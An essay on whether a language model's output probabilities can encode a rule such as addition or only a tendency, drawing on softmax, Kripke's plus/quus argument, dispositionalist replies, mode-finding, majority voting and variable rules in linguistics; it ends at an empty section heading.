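# Can a language model's output probabilities encode a rule, or only a tendency?

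## What a language model computes and what a rule requires

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each small piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these probabilities to build their replies one piece at a time. A rule determines which answers are correct. The rule for adding whole numbers makes 125 the only correct answer to 68 + 57, however often people or machines give a different one. Because language models add numbers, conjugate verbs and write working computer code, people naturally describe them as having learned the rules of arithmetic, grammar or Python. But a model assigns probabilities to wrong answers too, so it is not obvious how those probabilities could encode a rule. They may encode only a tendency, meaning a fact about how often a system produces each output, which does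 not by itself make any output correct.

The modern philosophical debate about what it takes to follow a rule goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gave it the form that most philosophers now discuss. Kripke's central example is the sum 68 + 57.

### From text to probabilities

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or short runs of digits from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts that vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. The cuts affect arithmetic because they determine how many steps a model needs to write a number. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes (Bie, Dick and colleagues, *AI-rithmetic*, 2026), so GPT-5 can write 125 as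 a single token, while a model with one token per digit needs three steps.

At each step the network computes one real number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and they work as scores. The network compresses the text so far into a single vector of a few thousand numbers, and the logit of a candidate token is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative, so logits are not yet probabilities. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

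$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponentials are all positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. If one token's logit exceeds another's by $d$, the first token is $e^d$ times as probable as the second.

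The probability of a longer text follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given the tokens before it:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A model asked for 68 + 57 might answer 125 with probability 0.97, 115 with probability 0.02, and anything else with probability 0.01. If 125 and 115 are single tokens, their probabilities are softmax outputs, and the logit of 125 is about 3.9 higher than that of 115. If the model writes digit by digit, the probability of each answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive digits. For 125, these might be 0.998 for "1", 0.975 for "2" and 0.997 for "5", which multiply to 0.97 (leaving aside the token that marks the end of the answer). The wrong answer 115 has the same first digit, but its second digit, "1", has a probability of only 0.02.

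Aboulalaâ stresses that the model's output is the entire probability distribution, and that choosing a token from it is a separate step. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in the example it always writes 125. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so 115 appears about once in fifty tries. Chatbots generally sample, often after adjusting the distribution, for instance with a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens it.

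### Why every wrong answer keeps some probability

Softmax gives every token with a finite logit a probability above zero, because the exponential of a real number is never zero. A probability of exactly zero would require a logit of minus infinity, which a network doing ordinary arithmetic on finite numbers does not produce. (On real hardware, a tiny enough probability will round to zero, but only because of the number format.) By the chain rule, the probability of any finite text is a product of positive numbers, so it is positive too. As answers to 68 + 57, "125", "115", "5" and "Thursday" all have some chance of appearing. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that a softmax model even gives some probability to token strings that its own tokenizer never produces, because the same characters can usually be split into tokens in several ways and the tokenizer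 uses only one of them.

*Sparse Text Generation* (2020) describes alternatives to softmax that can assign probabilities of exactly zero and that learn from data how many zeros to assign. But the usual training objective does not strongly favor zeros. The loss for each token of the corpus is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training therefore heavily penalizes a model for ruling out a token that occurs, but does not directly penalize it for leaving a little probability on one that never does. The chance of drawing such a token grows with the length of the text. In Aboulalaâ's illustration, implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, and the chance of drawing at least one of them over 500 tokens is practically 1.

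For this reason, many systems delete the low-probability tail before they draw a token. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, discards the rest and rescales the probabilities of those it kept. In the example, with 125 and 115 as single tokens and a threshold of 0.95, only 125 survives, so the system now never gets this sum wrong. It would be strange to say that it has therefore acquired the rule for addition, since raising the threshold to 0.98 brings 115 back without any change to the network. Truncation selects tokens by probability, not correctness, so if a model gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.97, the same cut would delete the right one.

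So a positive probability for a wrong answer is very weak evidence that a model has no rule. An engineer could build a softmax model that always adds correctly, with the right answer's logit 50 above every other, and each wrong answer would still have a probability of around $10^{-22}$. High probability is equally weak evidence that an answer is correct. Aboulalaâ concludes that high probability means "typical, not correct", because the target of training is the distribution of text that people write, in which ungrammatical sentences are rare but not impossible.

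### What a rule adds to a tendency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) introduces rules with the number series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. If the rule is "add 2", then 12, 14, 16 continues the series correctly and 13, 19, 20 does not. The rule determines every later number before anyone writes it, including the millionth, which probably nobody will ever write. Similarly, a child learns to add by practising on a few hundred sums, but the rule for addition determines the answer for any two numbers, however large.

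A person following a rule can also break it. People sometimes forget to carry when they add a long column of figures, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* observes that such lapses cast no doubt on whether they mean addition by "+". If anything, the lapses presuppose that they do, since the answer is a mistake only because the person was supposed to be adding.

If a bent coin lands heads 97% of the time, tails is not a mistake. No single toss can violate the tendency, because it already allows for tails 3% of the time. A language model's distribution looks much more like the coin than like the person adding. It does cover new cases, since the network will compute probabilities for any sum, including sums nobody has ever written down. But it gives each output only a probability, with nothing to mark the wrong outputs as wrong.

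### Plus and quus

Kripke's argument begins from the fact that anyone's past is finite. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. You now meet 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic replies that the right answer, given what you have always meant by "+", is 5. According to the sceptic you never meant addition. You meant a function that Kripke calls quus:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

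Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. Kripke agrees that it is mad to suggest you meant quus all along. But if the suggestion is false, some fact about you must make it false, and your past answers cannot be that fact. The same problem arises outside arithmetic. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's other example, in which "table" might always have meant *tabair*, which is a table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or a chair found there.

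The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and grants that you perfectly remember everything you have done and thought. The dispute is over which function your "+" stands for and what about you settles this.

Kripke makes two demands on any account of what makes it true that you mean addition by "plus". First, the fact it cites must pick out 4 as the right answer for 2 + 2, 110 for 55 + 55, 125 for 68 + 57, and so on for sums you will never meet. Second, the fact must show why you ought to give those answers. Kripke complains that a theory built on dispositions, which are facts about how a person would respond, predicts only that someone who means addition *will* answer 125. He wants an explanation of why that person *should* answer 125, even when tiredness or inattention leads them to answer something else.

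Nearly all philosophers accept the first demand, since a word that applied correctly to anything would have no meaning. They disagree about the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some read it as the claim that meaning creates real obligations, some reject that claim, and others take Kripke to be asking only for a justification, so that the answer is not an arbitrary guess. Even the weaker readings raise a problem for probabilities. If a model assigns 125 a probability of 0.97, you can expect it to answer 125, but it is hard to see how that probability could also make 125 the answer it ought to give.

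Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models, with training data taking the place of a person's past sums. When they tested models on addition, accuracy was close to perfect for numbers up to the lengths in each model's training data and collapsed for longer ones. The rule for addition is the same for longer numbers, so they read the collapse as a sign that the models had learned regularities tied to the lengths they were trained on. They argue that someone who had the rule should get worse gradually, as memory or precision fails.

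That seems too quick to me-free inspection of the curve alone, because a sudden drop can have other causes.

[Correction: the sentence just above came out garbled. It should read: "The curve alone does not establish this, because a sudden drop can have other causes."]

Barman and colleagues themselves cite work in which a model's success on longer numbers depends heavily on how it encodes each digit's position. A fault in that encoding would look more like a limit on carrying out the rule than like a different rule. Success on longer numbers would not have settled the matter either, because some quus-like function agrees with addition up to the longest sum anyone has tested.

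### One sum, two readings

Quus is a philosopher's invention, and no one expects a model to answer 5. A more realistic error is 115. In 68 + 57, the units column gives 8 + 7 = 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. The tens column gives 6 + 5 = 11, and the carried 1 makes it 12, so the sum is 125. Without the carried 1, the result is 115. What is the model doing when it gives this answer 2% of the time?

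On one reading, the system follows a single rule, addition, and 115 is a slip, meaning an output that breaks the rule the system is following. On the other, 115 comes from a mixture of regularities, meaning behaviour produced by two or more patterns, each in force some of the time. Here one pattern would be addition and the other would be adding each column without carrying. Under the second pattern, the right answers are 115 for 68 + 57, 28 for 19 + 19 and 75 for 47 + 38.

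Both readings fit the figures, so the distribution for this one sum does not favour either. Suppose the model follows addition but makes an error 3% of the time, and two-thirds of its errors are dropped carries. The probabilities are then 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. Now suppose instead that the model follows addition 98% of the time and gets 125 in 99% of those cases. The other 2% of the time, it follows the procedure without carrying and always gets 115. The probabilities are the same to two decimal places.

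The distinction comes from research on children. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, drew on thousands of pupils' subtraction tests and separated slips, which are unsystematic and unintended, from bugs, which are precise variants of the correct procedure. Knowing a child's bug lets a researcher predict which problems the child will get wrong and the exact digits of the wrong answers. They found a few pupils who switched from one bug to a related one mid-test, which they called tinkering. This is the nearest human precedent for a mixture, although the evidence was thin and the pupils were switching between faulty procedures. Because intention is awkward to apply to a neural network, the definition of a slip above mentions only the rule.

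*The Shape of Addition* (2026) gives some support for the slip reading inside a real model. Wen, Zhu and colleagues studied the open model Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. Noise sometimes pushes the estimate across a whole number, which makes the carry wrong by one. For the tens digit of 68 + 57, the carry potential is 15/10 = 1.5, which rounds down to 1, so noise would have to lower the estimate by more than 0.5 to produce 115.

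The errors of larger models suggest that they seldom drop a carry when a column sums to 15, which is well above the threshold of 10. Bie and colleagues had several models from 2025 add numbers of up to 100 digits. Failures to carry were common, but they clustered where a column summed to exactly 10, and unwanted carries clustered where it summed to 9. Models do drop carries, but the probability of 0.02 for 115 is an illustration, not a typical measurement.

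The choice determines whether 115 is a mistake by the model's own standard or only by ours. If the model follows addition, it has failed to do what its rule requires. If it was using a second procedure, 115 is correct by that procedure, and our objection is that the model used the wrong one. Kripke noticed that the form of an error matters as well as its frequency. He wrote that we still credit people with addition when their wrong answers are not bizarre, as 5 would be, but "seem to agree with ours in procedure", and 115 easily meets that condition.

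The model's output distribution could relate to a rule in four ways. The rule could be the most probable output, in which case it requires 125 and the other answers depart from it. The rule could be the whole distribution, so that giving 115 in one case out of fifty is part of what the model has learned to do. The rule could lie in the process that produces the probabilities, which would then be noisy evidence of it. Or the distribution may not determine a rule, in which case something else must make 115 wrong, such as the people who use the model and correct it.

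## The view that the rule is the most probable output

The simplest way to get a rule from a distribution is to consider only its most probable item, which statisticians call the mode. In the example of 68 + 57, the mode is 125, so on this view the model's rule requires 125.

The view has several strengths. A rule for addition has to supply one answer for each sum, and the most probable output does this, barring exact ties, even for new sums. The view also allows for mistakes. A draw of 115 is a mistake because it differs from the most probable output, even if nothing unusual happened when the model produced it. The tiny probabilities that softmax leaves on "5" and "Thursday" are no longer a puzzle, since they don't change which output is most probable.

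The mode can even follow a rule that nearly every sample breaks. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A model that has learned this collection perfectly will misspell about ten words in a typical story and write an error-free story only about once in 38,000 tries (0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003). Yet its most probable story has no errors, because at every word the correct spelling is more likely than any misspelling. The mode would therefore tell you more than a set of samples about whether the model had learned English spelling.

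The right answer to a long sum can be a model's most probable output even if the model nearly always gets the sum wrong. Suppose a model gets each digit of a 100-digit answer right with probability 0.97, independently of the others. It will get the whole answer right only about once in 21 tries. But the most likely wrong answers, which have a single wrong digit, will each appear at most about once in 680 tries.

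### Warren's stable dispositions

In *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), the philosopher Jared Warren defends a closely related view about people, that facts about how they would respond can settle what they mean. Kripke denied this, partly because people can be disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who systematically fails to carry the 1 and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith means whatever function Smith is disposed to compute, then 28 is the right answer by Smith's own standard, even though we want to say that Smith got the sum wrong.

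Warren's solution is to count only dispositions that meet three conditions, which Guardo (2021) sets out in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*. The person must be in a normal situation, where nothing outside or inside them interferes with their thinking, so answers they give when drunk or exhausted do not count. The disposition must be general, meaning they give the answer in the overwhelming majority of such situations. It must also be stable, which Guardo explains as a tendency to get the same answer again when you check and recheck. Warren's final formula, which Lane quotes in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, combines all three conditions. A numeral is someone's answer to a sum if they stably give it in the overwhelming majority of normal situations.

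Warren appeals to what he calls composite dispositions to handle sums so long that you would die before finishing them. You may still be disposed to do each step correctly, and the steps together determine an answer. This account would also fit the model that gets each digit right with probability 0.97, since it is strongly disposed to give each correct digit even though it is only weakly disposed to give the whole 100-digit answer.

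In Warren's own example of a mistake, someone forgets to carry the 1 in the 17th step of a long addition. Warren holds that this person has added incorrectly, rather than correctly computed some other function, because in normal situations they have a stable and general disposition to carry the 1 at that step. If the same reasoning applies to a language model, the output 115 is a slip.

The difficulty with this view is that a model that samples its answers with a fixed error rate never meets Warren's condition for stability. *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (Berg, 2025) gives his definition, on which an answer is stable if the ratio of other answers to it approaches zero as the number of independent attempts increases. (The Stanford Encyclopedia counts the queries a person has faced instead of attempts at a single sum, but the difficulty is the same.)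 If the model's error rate is 3%, the ratio of wrong to right answers approaches 3/97, or about 0.031, instead of zero.

People may not satisfy it either. A careful adder who lapses once in a thousand sums, and whose attempts are independent, also has a ratio that never reaches zero. Warren needs the normality condition to have already excluded nearly all the lapses, but admits, in a passage Berg quotes, that it may not exclude some interfering factors.

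One of two ways to bring the model back within the account is to discount the random draw as interference, like the effect of alcohol on a person. Warren decides what counts as interference by looking at the conditions in which a creature's abilities evolved and developed. Oxygen affects how people think, but it does not interfere, because people evolved in it. For a language model the nearest equivalent is training, which provides evidence both for and against treating the draw as interference. When a network learns to predict existing text, it does not sample from its distribution. Aboulalaâ notes that the contexts at this stage come only from the corpus, not from the model's own output. But later training often rewards a model for its own sampled answers, so for a modern chatbot the draw is part of the conditions in which its abilities developed.

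Discounting the draw also makes stability useless for separating what a speaker means from what they happen to say. Under greedy decoding, a model gives the same answer to the same question every time (apart from small numerical differences between runs), so its wrong answers are as stable as its right ones. The distinction then depends entirely on the other conditions.

Alternatively, the system can pool its draws and, after each one, report the most common answer so far. Early on, 115 might lead by chance, but with enough draws 125 takes the lead permanently, so the wrong reports stop and their ratio to the right ones does go to zero. This is also closer to what Guardo means by checking and rechecking. However, the pool has to keep growing. If the system instead reports the majority of five fresh draws each time, the ratio only falls to about 0.00026.

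Sceptics reply to Warren that someone with all the right dispositions might still mean a quus-like function and be getting the sums wrong. Guardo's objection doesn't depend on quus. The same person has dispositions when sober and dispositions when drunk, and both are equally real, so Guardo asks why only the sober ones should determine what "+" means. It would be circular to answer that the sober ones give the right sums, because the dispositions were supposed to determine which sums are right. Anyone who identifies a model's rule with its mode must also explain which peak of the distribution they mean and why that peak should determine the rule.

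### Which mode?

"The most probable output" could mean the text that greedy decoding produces, the most probable whole text, or the most probable final answer. These are the same when the answer is a single token, but they can differ when a model writes out intermediate steps or has several ways to phrase its reply.

Suppose a model is about to answer 68 + 57, and its first token can be A, B or C. After A it writes one of ten equally likely texts, each giving a different answer, none of them 125 or 115. After B it writes one of ten equally likely texts that all give the answer 125 in different words. After C it always writes the same text, which gives the answer 115.

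| First token | Probability | Texts that follow | Probability of each text | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 10 | 0.04 | ten different numbers, 0.04 each |
| B | 0.35 | 10 | 0.035 | 125, with 0.35 in total |
| C | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 115, with 0.25 in total |

The three modes give three different answers. Greedy decoding takes A, which has the highest probability at the first step (0.40), and produces one of the ten stray numbers. The most probable whole text starts with C and gives 115; it is about six times as probable as any other text. The most probable final answer is 125, because the probabilities of the ten wordings in branch B add up to 0.35.

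Only the last of them is correct here, and only because of the numbers used in the example. If the answer had been 115 in the texts after B and 125 in the text after C, the most probable text would have been correct and the most probable final answer wrong.

It can also be hard to find the most probable text. The usual method, beam search, extends each partial text by one token at each step and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable results. A beam search that keeps two partial texts would drop C at the first step and never find the text with probability 0.25, but one that keeps three would find it.

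Aboulalaâ treats the choice of an output as a decision with a score attached, so the mode a defender of the view should choose depends on the score. If you score one point for matching a text exactly and nothing for anything else, your best choice is the most probable text. But hardly anyone who asks for a sum wants to score the reply that way. They want the right number, however the model words it, so the best choice is the most probable final answer. There is some evidence that this choice also works better in practice. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the meaning a model sampled most consistently was more likely to be correct than its greedy output.

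The final answer therefore looks like the best candidate, but it raises a problem. A model's distribution assigns probabilities to strings of tokens without grouping those strings into answers. "125", "one hundred and twenty-five" and "the total is 125" belong together because of what they mean. Lane makes a related objection to Warren's account, which takes for granted what counts as the same question and the same response on different occasions. Lane argues that this assumes a solution to the problem the account is meant to solve, because the sceptic was asking what it is to go on in the same way.

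Lane's complaint is less of a problem for whole texts, since a programmer can define two outputs as the same when their tokens match. For final answers, someone who already understands the replies has to decide which ones to group. This is easy for sums, where a few lines of code that pick out the last number will usually do it. It is much harder for a question like "Why did the First World War start?", because people could reasonably disagree about whether two replies give the same answer.

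### When the most probable text is blank

Machine translation researchers had a more practical reason to distrust the most probable text. According to Yoshida and colleagues, Stahlberg and Byrne found in 2019 that a translation model's most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences they gave it. That year, Holtzman and colleagues showed that beam search made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce degenerate text.

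Yoshida and colleagues looked for exact modes in larger models. The number of possible texts is astronomical, but a partial text's probability can only fall as the text grows, so the search can abandon any partial text that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. Their Chinese-to-English translation model had an empty mode for 57.7% of its inputs. LLaMA-7B, a general language model from Meta, had one for 70.7% of a thousand prompts.

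They argue that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 useless outputs instead. Each good translation has a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each useless output has a probability of ε/10, so a good translation is the mode as long as ε is below one third. Now suppose the task is to write an abstract for a scientific paper, with $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts and the same 10 useless outputs. Each good abstract has so little probability that a useless output is the mode unless ε is below about $8 \times 10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion is useless, the mode is useless, even though sampling from the model produces a useless output only once in a trillion tries on average.

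Their measurements fit this explanation. The most probable output was empty more often for longer inputs, even though the translation model gave the empty output a lower probability as inputs got longer. There are more ways to translate a long sentence, so the probability of each good translation fell even faster.

If the rule were the most probable text, LLaMA-7B's rule for most of those prompts would have been to output nothing. That is a good reason to reject the whole-text version of the view, at least for open-ended tasks. It is a much weaker objection to the final-answer version, because the empty reply has only a tiny share of the probability once you add up all the acceptable replies. It is also a weak objection in arithmetic, because most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B's most probable output was not empty were requests for a fact with a single answer, as sums are.

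These were small models by today's standards, and the problem had already begun to shrink in 2023. Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions, had empty modes for 16% and 7.7% of the prompts. When Yoshida and colleagues searched only among texts of a given length, the modes of their translation and story-writing models were nearly always fluent, as long as that length allowed a full sentence. But chatbot developers did not go back to searching for modes. According to Aboulalaâ, beam search had disappeared from conversational systems by 2026, and several leading models no longer let users change their sampling settings. Users of those models cannot choose greedy decoding, so to find the most probable answer they have to ask the question many times and count how often each answer appears.

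### How a margin lets repeated sampling recover one answer

Counting works when there is a margin, or gap in probability, between the leading answer and its nearest rival. If the model that is right 97% of the time always gives the same wrong answer when it errs, which makes counting harder, taking the majority of three draws still reduces the error rate from 3% to about 0.26%. Five draws reduce it to about 0.026%.

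Meyerson and colleagues use a more efficient scheme. They keep drawing until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. With only two candidates, where the right one has probability p, the chance that the right one wins is

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

If a sequence of votes ends with the right answer k ahead and contains m wrong votes, it contains m + k right ones, so its probability is $p^{m+k}(1-p)^m$. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead and has probability $p^m(1-p)^{m+k}$. The first sequence is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as probable as the second. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the overall odds that the right answer wins, and the formula follows.

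With p = 0.97 and a required lead of 3, the wrong answer wins about once in 34,000 votes. With a lead of 5, it wins about once in 35 million, and a vote takes fewer than six draws on average. Voting takes more draws when p is closer to 0.5. If p is 0.6, you need a lead of 10 and an average of 48 draws to be right 98% of the time. If p is 0.501, you need a lead of about 1,150 and an average of more than half a million draws to be right 99% of the time.

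When there are many wrong answers, the right answer can win a vote with less than half of the probability, as long as it is more probable than each wrong answer. Meyerson and colleagues state their condition in roughly this form. In the example with branches A, B and C, a vote on final answers will eventually settle on 125, which has a probability of only 0.35, while a vote on whole texts will settle on the text with the answer 115. Someone therefore has to choose which mode to use before the vote, because voting does not resolve that question.

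Meyerson and colleagues tested their scheme on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier tests had found that leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but that their success rate fell to zero as more disks were added. The new system made a separate request to a model for each move, gave it only the information needed for that move, and held a vote on the reply. It also discarded replies with warning signs such as faulty formatting, because a model that gets the format wrong may also have got the reasoning wrong. It completed the 20-disk puzzle without an error, and relatively small models were enough.

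The formula shows how much of the success voting can explain. If the error rate is 3% per move, the chance of getting through 1,048,575 moves without voting has nearly 14,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. With voting, the chance is about 38% if the required lead is 4 and 97% if it is 5.

This is probably the best evidence for the view that the mode can act as a rule. The vote picked the right move over a million times in a row, so the right move must have been the most probable reply at practically every step, at least among the replies that survived the filter. If a wrong move had been slightly more probable at a handful of steps, even one such step would probably have ruined the run. But the researchers had divided the task in advance into small problems of the same kind, so the result is about how reliably models can carry out a procedure they are given.

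Computer scientists have used the same idea for decades. A randomized algorithm has bounded error if, on every input, it gives the right answer with a probability of at least 2/3. Computer scientists accept that such an algorithm solves its problem, rather than merely tending to solve it. If you run it 180 times and take the majority answer, a standard bound puts the chance of error below 1 in 22,000, and further runs reduce it exponentially. The 2/3 guarantee has to cover every input because, if the probability of a right answer could approach 1/2 as the inputs got longer, no fixed number of runs would be enough.

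Michael Rabin proved a result of this sort in *Probabilistic Automata* (1963). Rabin's machines read a string one symbol at a time, move at random among a finite number of internal states, and finish in an accepting state with some probability. You can use such a machine to sort strings by choosing a threshold, or cut-point, and accepting the strings whose probability is above it. The cut-point is isolated if no string's probability falls within some fixed distance of it. Rabin showed that when the cut-point is isolated, a finite machine with no randomness can accept exactly the same strings.

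The proof uses the machine's probability of being in each of its states after it has read the beginning of a string. If the same ending would take one beginning above the gap and another below it, their two sets of state probabilities must differ by at least a certain amount. Only finitely many sets can all be that far apart, so the machine without randomness needs only finitely many states to keep track of them. If there is no gap, the theorem fails. Rabin described a random machine with just two states whose different cut-points sort strings in uncountably many ways, which is more ways than there are possible computer programs.

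A random device with a margin that holds for every input, including untried ones, therefore computes a function that a simple deterministic device could also compute. The language models that Barman and colleagues tested are unlikely to have such a margin for addition, because their performance collapsed on longer numbers.

### Voting on a mixture

Does it follow that a model with a healthy margin is following the rule that the vote recovers? Consider a model that adds correctly on 60% of occasions and adds without carrying on the other 40%, choosing afresh each time. Asked for 68 + 57, it answers 125 with probability 0.6 and 115 with probability 0.4. If you require a lead of 20, the vote comes out as 125 in 99.97% of cases, after about a hundred draws on average. It comes out just as reliably as 38 for 19 + 19 and as 85 for 47 + 38. From the votes alone, you would conclude that the system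 adds and almost never slips. (Lowering the temperature far enough would have a similar effect.)

But by construction the model was following a different procedure 40% of the time. If you reverse the proportions, the same voting scheme almost always gives the answers you get without carrying, which are 115, 28 and 75. And if the model had only one procedure, addition, but accidentally dropped the carry 40% of the time, the votes on these sums would be the same as for the original mixture.

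Berg uses an example from ordinary language to show why less frequent uses shouldn't be dismissed as mistakes. Someone who nearly always uses "bank" for a financial institution may occasionally, and correctly, use it for the side of a river. A majority vote on what this person means by "bank" would always give the same answer, but that answer would be wrong whenever they talked about rivers.

The result can be stranger with three procedures. Suppose a model adds correctly with probability 0.40, never carries with probability 0.35, and with probability 0.25 carries only when a column sums to more than 10. The third procedure resembles the error pattern that Bie and colleagues found.

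| Sum | Addition (0.40) | Never carries (0.35) | Carries only above 10 (0.25) | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 115 | 125 | 125, with 0.65 |
| 64 + 56 | 120 | 110 | 110 | 110, with 0.60 |
| 168 + 234 | 402 | 392 | 302 | 402, with 0.40 |

None of the three procedures gives all three answers, 125, 110 and 402. Voting can recover these answers as reliably as you like, so the distribution does determine a function. But the model never uses that function to work out a sum.

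A defender of the view could accept this and say that the rule belongs to the system as a whole, whatever its parts are doing. That position is consistent but has odd results. If the model gives 110 a higher probability than 120 as the sum of 64 and 56, then it makes a mistake by its own standard when it correctly answers 120. By the same reasoning, landing tails would be a mistake for a bent coin that usually lands heads.

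Kripke's sceptic could question even a perfectly steady answer. Guardo (2023) argues in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge* that the sceptic can question answers to old problems as well as new ones. Even if you have answered 125 every time anyone asked you for 68 + 57, that doesn't settle whether 125 is correct given what you meant.

Berg objects that Warren treats the problem of error as one of eliminating errors, when the real problem is to explain what makes something an error. The same objection applies to voting, which is extremely good at eliminating errors but doesn't explain what makes them errors. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, the rules of the puzzle had already determined which moves were errors, and voting eliminated them. But if a model's most probable answer to 68 + 57 were 115, voting would eliminate 125 just as efficiently.

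## The view that the rule is the whole distribution, and what calibration shows

Voting recovers the most probable answer and discards the rest of the distribution, which the model also learned. If the rule is the whole distribution, a version of the model that always answered 68 + 57 with 125 would get the frequencies wrong.

This sounds perverse for addition, but it fits the way a model learns from text. Suppose that at some point in a sentence 97% of writers use one word and 3% use another. If the model gives the common word a probability of q and the rare word the rest, its average loss at that point is

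$$-0.97 \log q - 0.03 \log (1-q)$$

This is lowest when q is exactly 0.97, where the loss is about 0.135. Raising q to 0.999 increases it to 0.208. So pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict existing text, pushes the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in that text. (A model with no further training is a base model.)

Generated text preserves those frequencies only if the system draws every token from the model's unaltered probabilities. As Aboulalaâ points out, this reproduces the fitted distribution exactly, whereas greedy decoding, truncation and temperature all change it. If a continuation is correct in 45% of contexts of some kind, the system should write it 45% of the time, and writing it every time over-represents it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and calls it a "category error" to treat language models as deterministic programs, partly because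 a model's single greedy answer can look reliable when many of its sampled answers are not.

### Rules that are themselves probabilistic

The view is most convincing for rules that do not pick out one output. If you always play rock in rock-paper-scissors, you will lose to anyone who notices. The only strategy that no opponent can exploit is to play each move with probability one third. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy.

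*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar game, in which a language model guards four servers and can inspect one at a time. An attacker learns how often the model inspects each server and attacks the one inspected least. The attack fails only if the model inspects that server, so the attacker's success rate is 1 minus the smallest of the four probabilities. Those probabilities add to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/4, and the attacker succeeds at least 75% of the time. The model can hold the attacker to 75% only by inspecting each server with probability 1/4. On the view that the rule is the most probable output, there would be no rule here, because no server is more probable than the others.

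An instruction can also set a probabilistic rule. If you ask someone to say "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" otherwise, a person who always says "heads" has not followed the instruction. Greedy decoding cannot follow it either. *Heads or Tails* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked to flip a fair coin and leans only slightly toward heads. Under greedy decoding, the model answers "Heads" every time.

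The third example comes from sociolinguistics. English speakers often drop the final t or d in words like "west" and "missed". They drop it more often before a consonant ("west side") than before a vowel ("west end"), and less often when it marks the past tense. Guy (1980), in *Variation in the Group and the Individual*, treats this as a typical variable rule. William Labov introduced variable rules for patterns like this, and Cedergren and Sankoff (1974), in *Variable Rules*, worked out the mathematics. Linguists already had optional rules, which a speaker may or may not apply. Cedergren and Sankoff gave each optional rule a probability of applying, which depends on the surrounding sounds and possibly on the social setting. They treated speech as a statistical sample from a probabilistic competence. Competence is the linguists' term for what a speaker knows, as opposed to what the speaker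 does on a particular occasion.

Researchers can use these probabilities to predict rates for combinations of features that nobody has counted yet. In data from Spanish, French and English, Cedergren and Sankoff found that the features of a context tend to act independently. Suppose speakers drop the t in 80% of cases like "west side" and 50% of cases like "west end". The odds of dropping it are 4 to 1 before the consonant and even before the vowel, so a following vowel divides the odds by four. If speakers drop the t in 60% of cases like "missed calls" (odds of 1.5 to 1) and the vowel has the same effect, they should drop it in about 27% of cases like "missed us", which researchers can check against recordings.

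Linguists have disagreed about whether such probabilities belong to a speaker's knowledge. Weinreich, Labov and Herzog argued in *Directions for Historical Linguistics* (1968) that describing variable usage gives a better account of competence. Yang (2008) attributes to Labov the view that "the individual's knowledge of language is inherently variable". Yang adds that this view is compatible with discrete categories, because the probabilities govern a choice between discrete options. Others instead attribute the variation to competing grammars in the same speaker. By 1979 the view that a speaker's knowledge is variable had drawn enough criticism that Sankoff and Labov published a long reply, *On the uses of variable rules*.

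Variable rules are good evidence that a probability can be part of what someone has learned, but weaker evidence that a probability can make speech correct or incorrect. A speaker who pronounces every t may sound stiff but has not made a mistake. In the server game and the coin instruction, by contrast, producing the wrong probabilities is clearly a failure.

### What counts as breaking a probabilistic rule

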